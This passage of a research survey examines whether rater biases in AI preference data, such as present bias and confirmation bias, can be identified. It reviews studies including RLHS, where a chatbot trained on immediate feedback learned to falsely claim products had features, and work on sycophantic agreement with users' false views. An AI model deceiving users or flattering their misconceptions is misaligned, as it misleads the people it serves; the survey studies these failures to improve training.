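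With timestamps and rater IDs, an auditor could look for drift within sessions, stronger shifts on sensitive topics, and raters who change together after a shared event such as new instructions. The hypothesis would lose support if the drift disappeared after accounting for topic, chatbot version and changes to the instructions. Even a clear link with exposure would not prove that exposure caused the drift, because the mix of tasks may have changed at the same time.

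The audit that outsiders could run examines chatbots instead of raters. It uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. It measures features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how often answers suggest practical help. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan to check whether these measures are reliable in a pilot on three successive training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an openly released model.

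They have not yet reported any results from the pilot or any data on raters. The pilot could not test the claim about human raters anyway, because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for the new comparisons used to train Tulu. A direct test would compare raters working under neutral and stressful conditions. They note that this would need ethical review because it could retraumatise people.

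## Can short-sightedness be told apart from a real preference for sooner rewards?

A rater who prefers code that runs immediately may be neglecting later consequences, or the user may really need the code today. The label is the same in both cases. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1950s, using choices about snacks, money and deadlines. Even with data that are usually richer than preference labels, they can separate the two explanations only under fairly special conditions.

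### Discount curves and broken plans

A discount curve gives the weight a person puts on a reward at each delay, compared with the same reward now. Three forms are common:

- Exponential discounting multiplies the weight by the same factor for every period of delay. With a factor of 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73.
- Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward after t periods a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. With k = 1, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25, so they fall steeply at first and then more slowly.
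- Present-biased discounting, also called quasi-hyperbolic, is exponential except that a present-bias factor also multiplies everything later than now. With a present-bias factor of 0.7 and a long-run factor of 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.63, 0.57 and 0.51.

(Economists usually write the present-bias factor as β, but it has nothing to do with a rater's sensitivity.)

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone considering a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, each one period apart. Going home is worth 0. If a reward t periods away is weighted by 1/(1 + t), the plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1, so the person prefers it to going home. Once they have bought the membership, exercise is due now and the rest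 of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

The exponential curve is the only discount curve that never produces this kind of reversal. With exponential discounting, each period that passes rescales all the remaining rewards by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same.

What the person does also depends on whether they foresee the reversal. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person expects to follow the plan, buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never buys the membership. An observer can't tell the sophisticated person from somebody who thinks exercise isn't worth the effort.

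### Knowing the curve is not enough

Suppose we somehow know that a person is naive and discounts by 1/(1 + t), and that their β is 1. They buy a membership 73% of the time, and once they have it they exercise 27% of the time. The log-odds are 1 and −1. At least two sets of rewards produce exactly these figures:

| Person | Reward for buying | Reward for exercising | Later benefit | Value of exercise without discounting |
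|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to exercise but gives in | −1 | −16 | 30 | 14 |
| Just likes being a member | 1 | −1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

A reminder to go to the gym would help a member who wants to go but gives in to the temptation to skip, and would only annoy one who just likes being a member. We can't tell them apart from their behaviour, because choices reveal only the differences in value between the options at each decision. The benefit of exercise arrives later, when there is nothing left to decide, so no choice directly measures how large it is.

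Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. Suppose a second discount curve gives the next period a different weight from the person's own curve. In nearly every environment, and for every reward function, there is another reward function that leads to the same behaviour under the person's curve but different behaviour under the second. An assistant therefore can't work out from a person's behaviour what they would do if they were less short-sighted, even with unlimited data and the right curve. This result is narrower than Armstrong and Mindermann's, since it allows the observer to know exactly how the person plans.

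### What comparisons at different delays reveal

Comparisons can do better than observed behaviour if the collector controls what happens and when. Suppose two answers to a scheduling request are identical except that one saves the user an hour. The log-odds of choosing that answer are β × (weight at that delay) × (value of an hour). If we vary when the hour is saved and divide each log-odds by the log-odds for an hour saved today, β and the value of an hour cancel. What remains is the discount curve. In the following example, raters choose the time-saving answer 88% of the time when the saving is immediate, and all three curves give next week half the weight of today:

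| Curve | Today | In one week | In two weeks | In three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, factor 0.5 | 88% | 73% | 62% | 56% |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 88% | 73% | 66% | 62% |
| Present-biased, factors 0.6 and 0.83 | 88% | 73% | 70% | 67% |

With 1,000 labels at each delay, the estimated weight at three weeks has a standard error of about 0.035 on the hyperbolic curve. That is small enough to tell a weight of 0.25 from one of 0.125.

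The calculation assumes that an hour is worth the same at every date, that β doesn't depend on the delay, and that nothing else pushes raters towards one answer. If distant savings are harder to picture, β falls with delay and the result looks like discounting. Doubt also looks like discounting, since a rater who thinks a promised saving has only an even chance of happening will give it half the weight without being impatient.

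The economist Richard Thaler described people who prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in a year and a day to one apple in a year. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, point out that even this classic example depends on an apple's value staying the same over time. People who are hungrier today could give the same answers.

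We can measure the curve well and still not know which part of it is a mistake. Many economists treat the long-run factor as a taste and the present-bias factor as an error, but that is a normative assumption. Someone who needs the hour today because of a deadline might reasonably reject that assumption.

### Would the rater change their mind?

The answers in a pattern like Thaler's don't contradict each other, because the person gave them all on the same day. People often take such a pattern as a sign that someone will abandon their plans, but to see whether the person would switch to one apple a year later, we have to ask again.

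Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that are easy to confuse:

- Stationarity means that, on any one date, moving two payments equally far into the future does not change which one the person prefers.
- Time invariance means that a person who faces the same choice on a later date, with the same delays, gives the same answer.
- Time consistency means that the person's ranking of two dated payments does not change as the dates approach.

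Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. We therefore have to assume time invariance to predict a change of mind from answers that depend on delay, and we can't check that assumption with labels collected on one date.

Halevy tested all three with first-year economics students in Vancouver. In week 0, they chose between $100 that day and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, and made the same choices for payments in weeks 4 and 5. In week 4, they chose again between $100 at once and a payment a week later. Halevy compared the amounts at which each student became willing to wait:

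| Which answers differed | Students | Did delay matter in week 0? | Had they changed their mind by week 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | No | No |
| Only the one given in week 4 | 25 | No | Yes |
| Only the advance one about weeks 4 and 5 | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Only the one about payment in week 0 | 15 | Yes | No |
| All three | 24 | Yes | Yes |

Of the 61 students who changed their minds, 25 had given answers in week 0 that did not depend on delay. Of the 51 whose week 0 answers did depend on delay, 15 kept to their plans. Among the 61 who changed their minds, 37 became less patient, which isn't significantly more than half. A second group of 59 students, who did not know that they would choose again, showed similar patterns. Some of the differences are only a dollar and may be noise. Ignoring those raises the share of consistent students in the main group from 48% to 60%.

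Halevy suggests two explanations for these patterns that don't involve weak will. Students may not have fully trusted the experimenter to pay them later, and some may have been short of cash in one of the two weeks. In at least one of the lists with an immediate payment, 25 students refused to wait for any amount offered, and only four of them gave the same answer in both weeks.

### Good reasons for a change of mind

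So we need data from two dates. In the best-known study of this kind, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked people to choose a snack a week in advance, then unexpectedly let them choose again on the day. About 50% chose a healthy snack in advance, but only about 20% did on the day. This looks like a clear case of temptation, and economists often cite it as one.

Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, prove that data of this kind can almost never rule out consistent planning, because people learn things between the two dates, such as how hungry they are. In their example, which reproduces the snack figures, each person has a 20% chance of feeling so full on the day that the healthy snack is better by 5, and an 80% chance that the unhealthy one is better by 1. Anyone who doesn't yet know how they will feel should order the healthy snack, because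 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. If 38% of people are in this position and the other 62% already know, then 38% + 0.2 × 62% ≈ 50% choose the healthy snack in advance, and 20% choose it on the day. Around 30% of people therefore switch to the unhealthy snack and nobody switches the other way, without anyone making a mistake.

With two options, the data contradict consistent planning only if people who chose one option in advance would always choose the other on the day. Even if 99% of them switched to the unhealthy snack, consistent planning could explain it, as long as the choice mattered more than 99 times as much in the remaining 1% of cases. That is hard to believe about a snack, so the theorem doesn't make temptation an unlikely explanation. But it does show that the case for temptation depends on beliefs about how strongly people feel and what they learn, which we can't get from the reversal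 alone.

The same problem affects estimates of how present-biased people are. In another of Strack and Taubinsky's examples, a person must divide some work between two dates. In advance they split it evenly, but when the first date arrives they leave themselves only 45% of the work for that day on average. The present-bias factor that fits these data depends on what we think the person has learned in the meantime, and on how fast work becomes more unpleasant as it piles up:

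| What the person learns before the second decision | Present-bias factor if the cost is effort squared | Present-bias factor if the cost is effort cubed |
|---|---|---|
| How hard the work will be on both dates, independently (the usual assumption) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| How hard it will be on the later date | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| How hard it is on the first date | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| As above, and difficulty now predicts a smaller change in difficulty later | 0.56 | 0.15 |
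| As above, but difficulty now predicts a larger change in difficulty later | 1.53 | 8.17 |

A factor of 1 means no present bias, and a factor above 1 means the person gives the future extra weight. The same choices are therefore compatible with both severe short-sightedness and its opposite. In data from a well-known experiment of this type, any factor between 0.66 and 1.12 fits, even after Strack and Taubinsky exclude the most extreme 20% of estimates.

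There is also evidence that new information and passing moods matter a great deal. In a food-choice study that measured people twice, their tendency to switch to unhealthier food on one occasion had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.33 with their tendency on the other. A stable bias should produce a much higher correlation.

It is similarly hard to tell why a rater chooses maintainable code on Monday but a quick fix on Friday. The quick fix may be tempting because the release is close, or the rater may have learned that the release can't wait.

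### Putting a price on the change

Strack and Taubinsky show that we can identify short-sightedness if people price each option in something whose value stays the same between the two dates, such as money they will receive much later. These prices measure how strongly people prefer an option, which their choices alone do not. Suppose someone would give up $1 of that money in advance to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, there is a 0.8 probability that they would give up $1 to get the unhealthy snack instead, and a 0.2 probability that they would give up $5 to get the healthy one. On average, the healthy snack is then worth 0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20 more to them than the unhealthy one. If they were consistent, their price in advance would equal their average price on the day, so the drop from $1 to $0.20 reveals an inconsistency.

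The same idea can measure present bias. If a person's present-bias factor is 0.8 and they ask for $8 of later pay to do some work next week, they will ask for $10 on average when the day comes. The method requires that the person's mood doesn't change how much they value the money, and that the sums are small or we know how their value grows with the amount. Temptation can cause this gap between the two prices, but so can misjudging how hungry one will be or how long work will take. Strack and Taubinsky's definition of a consistent planner excludes people who make such misjudgments, because it requires correct expectations.

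### Deadlines and repeated choices

Without any prices, procrastination may not be enough to reveal short-sightedness, because even a patient person may put off a task in the hope of an easier day. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, consider a person who can do a task on any day before a deadline, and whose cost or benefit from doing it varies randomly from day to day. They prove that if the chance of doing the task never falls as the deadline approaches, any degree of present bias, including none, fits the data under some distribution of daily costs or benefits. The proof covers people who foresee their own present bias completely and people who do not foresee it at all.

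In one example, two people have 30 days to pay a parking fine. One has no present bias, the other has a present-bias factor of 0.8, and their costs differ somewhat. On any given day, if they have not already paid, their chances of paying differ by less than half a percentage point, and they wait until the last day about equally often.

Assuming a standard distribution for the payoffs often produces a wrong estimate of present bias. Heidhues and Strack simulated a person with no present bias, whose true present-bias factor is therefore 1. The person's daily payoffs followed a uniform distribution, and the analyst was given the correct mean and variance. An analyst who assumed a normal distribution estimated a factor of about 0.82. One who assumed an extreme-value distribution, which leads to the Bradley–Terry formula when it describes random errors, estimated about 0.56. Most of the wrong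 models fitted almost perfectly, so the analyst would have had little warning of the error.

Abbring and colleagues reach a more positive result for people who make a series of related choices. In their model,

log-odds of an option = its advantage now + (present-bias factor × long-run factor) × its advantage in expected future value

As in other models of choice over time, the choices alone don't identify the factors. We can narrow them down if we know of situations in which an option is worth the same now but leads to different prospects later. For a shopper with brand loyalties, differences in a rival brand's price today may create such situations, because that price helps predict future prices but doesn't change how much the shopper enjoys the preferred brand. Any difference in choices between these situations must reflect how much the person cares about the future. With two such restrictions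 and at least three periods of choices, usually only a limited number of pairs of factors fit, and sometimes only one. This result assumes that people foresee their own present bias.

In practice the estimates are imprecise. Abbring and colleagues ran 100 simulations, each of a million people with a present-bias factor of 0.8 and a long-run factor of 0.5. The estimated product of the two factors was close to its true value of 0.4, but the separate estimates were spread widely along the curve of pairs with that product. A person with a present-bias factor of 0.5 and a long-run factor of 0.8 would have the same product, but would need a much larger correction if we count only present bias as a mistake. The correction therefore depends on the present-bias factor itself, which is hard to estimate separately.

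### Inferring temptation from a route

All these methods try to estimate discounting with as few assumptions as possible. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) instead makes strong assumptions and jointly estimates what a person likes, what they believe, how they discount and how noisily they choose.

In the examples, people walk through a small town to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to another branch closer to where she started. The model can explain her route by naive hyperbolic discounting, because a naive discounter would set out for the café and give in when the doughnuts were near. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop, which fits a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter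 who foresees the temptation.

When one person chose doughnuts on two trips and the café on a third, the model gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café. A model that ignores temptation would infer that they preferred doughnuts and treat the café trip as noise. Evans and colleagues compared the first model's estimate with the judgements of 50 people, 54% of whom thought the person preferred the café. The paper presents this as agreement with the model, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly split. Even a clear majority would show only that people share assumptions about behaviour.

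Alice may also have taken this route because she did not know that the nearer doughnut shop was open, or because she liked the second one better. When participants did not know what the walker believed, they judged explanations like these more plausible than temptation, and the model also ranked them higher. The model can compare the possible explanations only because Evans and colleagues limited it to a few kinds of planner and gave each a prior probability. Most of its evidence about temptation comes from the route, which a pairwise label such as "doughnuts over café" does not record.

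### Do raters judge the outcome or the decision?

So far we have assumed that raters add up the rewards of what they see, perhaps with discounting. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) questions this assumption for raters who compare short clips of behaviour. In one of its examples, a car in one clip speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, while a car in the other escapes a crash with only a scrape. Most people would probably prefer the clip with the scrape, even though its total reward is lower because nothing bad has happened yet in the other clip.

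Knox and colleagues propose that raters judge the quality of the decisions instead. They measure this by regret, which in a predictable environment is

regret = best achievable value at the start − (rewards during the clip + best achievable value at the end)

The car that speeds towards the wall has high regret because its prospects are much worse at the end of the clip than at the start. To test the regret model, Knox and colleagues taught people a simple delivery game, including its rewards, and then collected 1,812 preferences between clips from 50 of them. The regret model predicted the choices modestly better, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for summed rewards and 0.69 for a coin toss. This means the regret model typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model and 50% for the coin. However, the participants knew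 the game's rewards, whereas people who rate chatbot answers have no list of rewards to go by.

This matters for short-sightedness because the two models imply different corrections. Suppose a rater marks down a quick code fix because of the trouble it will cause next month. If an analyst assumes the rater judged only the visible answer, the estimated reward for the code itself will be too low. If the analyst then subtracts a penalty for next month's trouble, that trouble is counted twice.

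Standard chatbot training treats a whole answer as a single step. Knox and colleagues show that under the summed-reward model, every discount factor fits single-step comparisons equally well, because there is no later step for it to multiply. Under the regret model the discount factor does affect the labels, but only because the model assumes that raters know the best course of action and take its consequences into account, which short-sighted raters fail to do.

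### Feedback after the consequences

A data collector can ask raters for their preferences after they have seen the consequences, instead of estimating how they discount the future. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated this approach with chatbots that advise shoppers. The shopper needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which products have it. A purchase without the feature scores −1, no purchase scores 0, and a suitable purchase scores up to 1, with the cheapest suitable option scoring 1.

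When feedback came straight after the conversation, training steadily raised the shoppers' satisfaction while their true score fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When feedback came after a simulation of what the shopper bought and whether it met their needs, satisfaction and the true score rose together. With this feedback, the chatbot admitted that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

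A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the shoppers who gave this feedback, so the training results are not evidence about how human raters discount future rewards. Liang and colleagues also ran an online study with people, who made better purchases and were more satisfied when they used chatbots trained on hindsight feedback. That supports the training method but does not measure how the raters weighed the future.

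The shoppers cared about getting the right television, but the chatbot had misled them about which one it was, so the cause of this failure also differs from impatience. Feedback in hindsight works because the shopper no longer has to predict the outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation need not be accurate as long as the chatbot's answer can't influence it, because raising false hopes then doesn't improve the feedback the chatbot receives.

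A difference between immediate and delayed feedback could come from a wrong forecast, discounting, or both. A data collector could partly separate these causes by telling a random half of raters in advance exactly what each answer will lead to. If the informed raters' choices match those of raters who have seen the consequences, the difference probably came from a wrong forecast. If informed raters still choose the answer with the quicker payoff, a wrong forecast can't fully explain the difference.

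Even then, treating the judgment made in hindsight as the correct one is an assumption. A gym member may give the effort of a workout too much weight beforehand, but may well give it too little afterward, when the effort is over and the benefits are still to come.

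## Can confirmation bias be told apart from honest differences in belief?

A rater who is sure that a supplement works will probably prefer the answer that says so. People use the term "confirmation bias" for this kind of choice, and also for a fault in learning, in which someone gives evidence against their view less weight than it deserves. The choice may be reasonable, because anyone who believes a claim should expect an answer that denies it to be wrong. Underweighting the evidence is an error, but you can't tell from a single preference label how the rater came to hold the belief.

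### A bonus for agreement

Suppose two answers to a factual question contradict each other and only one is correct. We can add an agreement term to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds of choosing the correct answer = quality gap ± agreement bonus

The sign is plus for raters who already believed the correct answer and minus for raters who believed the wrong one. With a quality gap of 1 and a bonus of 1.5, the raters choose as follows:

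| Rater's belief before reading | Log-odds of choosing the correct answer | Share who choose it |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 92% |
| False | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 38% |

If the dataset records each rater's belief, we can calculate the bonus and the quality gap from the two log-odds, as with display order. If it doesn't, we see only the pooled share, which depends on how many raters started with the true belief. The pooled share is 81% if four-fifths of them did and 54% if three-tenths did.

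Without the bonus, 73% of raters would choose the correct answer in either case. The bonus therefore makes the labels more accurate when most raters are right and less accurate when most are wrong. We can call the bonus an error in a particular case only if we know the correct answer.

Recorded beliefs are also weaker evidence than recorded positions, because software can't assign beliefs at random. Raters with true beliefs may know more about the subject and see more clearly why the correct answer is better. If they see a quality gap of 2 and everyone else sees a gap of 0, a bonus of only 0.5 produces the same table.

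The same table can arise with no bonus. Suppose raters care only about accuracy, and they favor an answer they are sure is correct over one they are sure is wrong by 5 in log-odds. A rater who thinks the correct answer has a 75% chance of being right gives it an expected advantage of 5 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 2.5. A rater who thinks it has a 45% chance gives it 5 × (0.45 − 0.55) = −0.5. These raters are honestly acting on different estimates, but their labels match those of raters who reward agreement for its own sake.

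### The user's view and the rater's view

Requests to chatbots often reveal what the user thinks, as in "I've read that this supplement works, so how much should I take?" Sycophancy is the tendency of chatbots to go along with such views even when the views are false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest that raters might reward it because they share the user's misconception, or because they know better but favour the answer that feels more supportive.

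These reasons call for different remedies, and we can separate them if the rater and the user are different people. In the following example, the quality gap is 1, agreement with the rater's own belief adds 1 and agreement with the user adds 0.5:

| Rater's belief | User's stated view | Log-odds of choosing the correct answer | Share who choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 92% |
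| True | False | 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 82% |
| False | True | 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 62% |
| False | False | 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 38% |

When people rate answers to their own requests, as visitors to Chatbot Arena do, only the top and bottom rows occur. Those rows show the combined effect of 1.5, but not how much each effect contributes. To measure the effect of the user's view directly, a collector can write two versions of each request, one with a true claim and one with a false claim, and assign them to raters at random. Measuring the other effect still requires asking the raters what they believe.

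Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that people who label answers to their own requests produce more sycophantic reward models than independent raters do, because the requests already contain the labelers' own misconceptions.

### Do preference labels favour agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed existing human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. People also sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. According to *PARROT* (2025), the analysis used about 15,000 comparisons, and matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being chosen by about 6%. Shapira and colleagues note that this effect remained after Sharma and colleagues controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

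Later studies have looked at what kind of agreement raters favour. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Comforting someone who is upset is often the right thing to do, so this preference is hard to classify as a bias.

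In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement in three datasets. These were Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request; Chatbot Arena; and Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. A language model judged whether each user claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. It flagged answers for inappropriate agreement when they failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

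| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately | Only the rejected answer agreed inappropriately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 6.6% | 6.5% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and falls mostly where agreement is appropriate. However, the differences for inappropriate agreement are small (0.1 to 2.3 percentage points) largely because both answers usually got the same verdict. Where exactly one answer agreed inappropriately, raters chose it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The corresponding figures for agreement of any kind are 59%, 59% and 52%, so raters in the first two datasets favoured unwarranted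 agreement nearly as often as agreement in general.

Raters also disliked answers that wrongly contradicted the user. In Chatbot Arena, when only one answer strongly challenged a valid claim, voters chose the other 74% of the time. They were right to, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on these labels may still learn that agreement is good in general.

The pattern varies a lot with the topic and the people. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than they rejected it, by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, they rejected it more often, by 2.3 points. In Chatbot Arena, where users judge answers to their own prompts, people who seemed open to correction slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when their claim was invalid.

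These figures depend on the language model's judgements. It matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test items, but when three models graded the same answers, any two agreed on the flag for inappropriate agreement only 71–78% of the time. The comparison also doesn't control for the answers' other qualities, so some of the preference may be for clarity or warmth that tends to accompany agreement. The analysis doesn't separate the rater's own belief from the user's in any of the three datasets.

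Reward models trained on preference labels seem to score agreement with the user above correction in a minority of cases. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

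Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the Bradley–Terry model fits, these scores depend on the log-odds that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one, averaged over pairs. How often raters prefer agreement therefore does not necessarily predict the scores. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, where agreeing is dangerous. The average log-odds are then about −0.1, so the learned reward favours correction on average, even though most raters preferred agreement in nine of the ten pairs.

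### How evidence could separate honest from biased raters

Honest raters with different beliefs should respond to the same evidence in the same way. Under Bayes' rule, if a study's result is four times as likely when a claim is false as when it is true, everyone should divide their odds on the claim by four. Someone who gave the claim a 90% chance should lower that to 69%, and someone who gave it 10% should lower that to about 3%. If the person who started at 90% drops only to 85%, they have given the study about a third of the weight they should have.

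This test requires raters to state their beliefs before and after seeing the study, and it assumes that they all trust the study equally. People who disagree about supplements often also disagree about who does reliable research on them, so a believer's small change of mind may reflect honest distrust of the source.

Biechy and colleagues' model, introduced in the second section, describes a user who chooses repeatedly among uncertain options. It assumes that the observer sees only these choices and never asks about beliefs. We can think of the user's belief about each option as a tally of successes and failures, starting with a few imaginary results that represent prior expectations. Before each choice, the user draws a plausible success rate for each option from these beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw, a rule known as Thompson sampling. The option then succeeds or fails,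 and the user adds the result they perceived to its tally.

A fixed distortion misreads outcomes at constant rates, whatever the user believes:

perceived success rate = (chance of recognising a success × true rate) + (chance of misreading a failure × (1 − true rate))

The distortion can reverse the order of the options. If the user recognises only 30% of successes and misreads 80% of failures as successes, options that succeed 60% and 40% of the time appear to succeed 50% and 60% of the time, so the user will come to favour the worse one.

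As in the second section's example, an observer can't tell this user's choices from those of an unbiased user whose options really succeed 50% and 60% of the time. The proof works round by round. If the two users start a round with the same beliefs, each choice and each recorded result is as likely for one as for the other, so their beliefs continue to match. In simulations of six such pairs of users over 500 rounds, trained classifiers identified the biased user 49.5–50.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

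### Exposing confirmation bias with forced failures

Confirmation bias grows with the user's confidence. In Biechy and colleagues' model, the user recognises every success but is more likely to misread a failure as a success the more they expect the option to succeed. In one of their simulations, a user who expects an option to succeed half the time misreads 75% of its failures, while one who expects it to succeed 90% of the time misreads 99%.

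Each misread failure increases the user's confidence, which makes the next failure easier to misread. Biechy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the starting beliefs, the user has some chance of choosing an inferior option forever. In a simulation with four options, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones after 1,000 rounds, compared with always choosing the best option.

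The paper leaves open whether an observer could detect this kind of bias just by watching. It proves that an observer who can make an option fail repeatedly can detect it, provided that the user starts out confident enough in that option. In one simulation, the user's tally for the option stands at five successes and one failure, so they expect it to succeed 83% of the time. After 16 forced failures, the tallies are very different:

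| User | Tally after 16 forced failures | Expected success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 5 successes, 17 failures | 23% |
| Misreads every failure | 21 successes, 1 failure | 95% |

The user expects the other two options to succeed about 33% and 38% of the time, so an unbiased user will probably switch to one of them, while a biased user will almost certainly stay. With 16 forced failures, an observer could tell the two apart with 95% accuracy. A gentler version of the test, in which the option fails only when the user picks it voluntarily, took 27 rounds to reach the same accuracy. In that version, an unbiased user experienced about 10 failures on average before switching. Both versions needed far fewer rounds than the 260 that the theory guarantees are enough.

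These numbers, however, come from a simulated user with an extreme bias, who misread more than 99.9% of failures at the start. We calculated the starting rates for two weaker settings in the paper. The gentler test still worked in 34 rounds when the user initially misread 92% of failures. At 89%, it did not reach 95% accuracy within 600 rounds, while the coercive version needed 24. People with a mild confirmation bias probably misread far fewer than 89% of their failures.

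The test also requires the observer to know how much evidence the user had beforehand. A user whose tally is 500 successes and 100 failures also expects a success rate of 83%, but 16 more failures would lower that only to 81%. An honest user with this much experience would keep choosing the option, just as the biased user does. Their expectation would fall below that of the best alternative only after more than 700 consecutive failures.

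Forced failures don't always reveal fixed distortions either. A user who misses some successes but never misreads a failure records every forced failure just as an unbiased user would, so the two remain indistinguishable. If the user does misread some failures, forced failures make the two distinguishable, but Biechy and colleagues do not work out how quickly.

They also tested a small language model, Qwen3-4B. Given only users' choices, it identified biased users with 49–51% accuracy. Adding records of the forced failures raised its accuracy to 68% for the coercive test and 55% for the gentler one. Its confidence scores were more informative than its yes-or-no verdicts. At best, a randomly chosen biased user got a higher score than a randomly chosen unbiased one 92% of the time.

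In another experiment, Qwen3-4B played the user and reported whether an option had succeeded. It never reported a success as a failure, but after reading a track record that suggested a high success rate, it reported up to 35% of failures as successes. That resembles confirmation bias, but it is much weaker than the bias in the simulations, so the gentler test would probably miss it.

None of these experiments involved people. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and say that developers should never fabricate outcomes. The setting also differs from preference labelling, where someone who compares two texts usually never learns whether the chosen one was right, so there is no outcome for an observer to change. A data collector could instead give a random half of raters evidence against a claim and see whether they still choose the answer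 that supports it, but would again not know how strong the raters' earlier evidence was.

### What raters believe an AI did

Some wrong labels come from false beliefs about the answer itself. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. They sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because they valued the right outcome but misjudged what had happened.

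Lang and Forré propose interpreting a rater's feedback as a judgment of what the rater thinks the AI did. They treat the rater's score as the sum of the features the rater believes are present, each multiplied by how much the rater values it. We can solve for the values if we know those beliefs and the rater has judged enough different combinations of features.

Suppose a rater gives a score of 2 to a working program whose security flaw they haven't noticed. We learn from this score that a working program is worth 2 to them, but we learn nothing about how they value security flaws. Even a reward function that favours flaws would fit the score. If the rater gives another working program −1 because they do notice its flaw, a flaw must be worth −3, so they would have given the first program −1 too if they had noticed its flaw.

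The correction depends on knowing which flaws the rater missed. If we wrongly assume that the rater noticed the flaw in the first program, we might conclude that they don't mind flaws. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to approximate raters' beliefs, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this. Its main results also assume that raters give numerical scores, though an appendix extends the theory to choices in a special case.

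### What raters believe an AI can do

A rater may also choose one behaviour over another because of what they expect the AI to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for an excellent driver and much worse for a poor one. A rater who prefers the long road may be cautious by nature, or may just doubt the car's abilities.

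Their model modifies the regret model from the previous section by replacing the assumption that the AI will act as well as possible afterwards with whatever the rater expects it to do. They prove that, in a simple setting with noiseless labels, if the rater misjudges how well the AI will do after an action, the resulting loss is at most the size of that error divided by (1 − discount factor). With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is at most ten times the error.

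Raters with accurate beliefs about an agent do not always train it best. Dandekar and colleagues simulated raters who guided an agent across a grid with cliffs, and varied both how often the agent moved at random and how often the raters thought it did. Accurate beliefs gave the best results in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the agent moved at random 10% of the time, and it scored 3.11 on average when the raters assumed it never moved at random and 1.47 when they assumed the correct rate.

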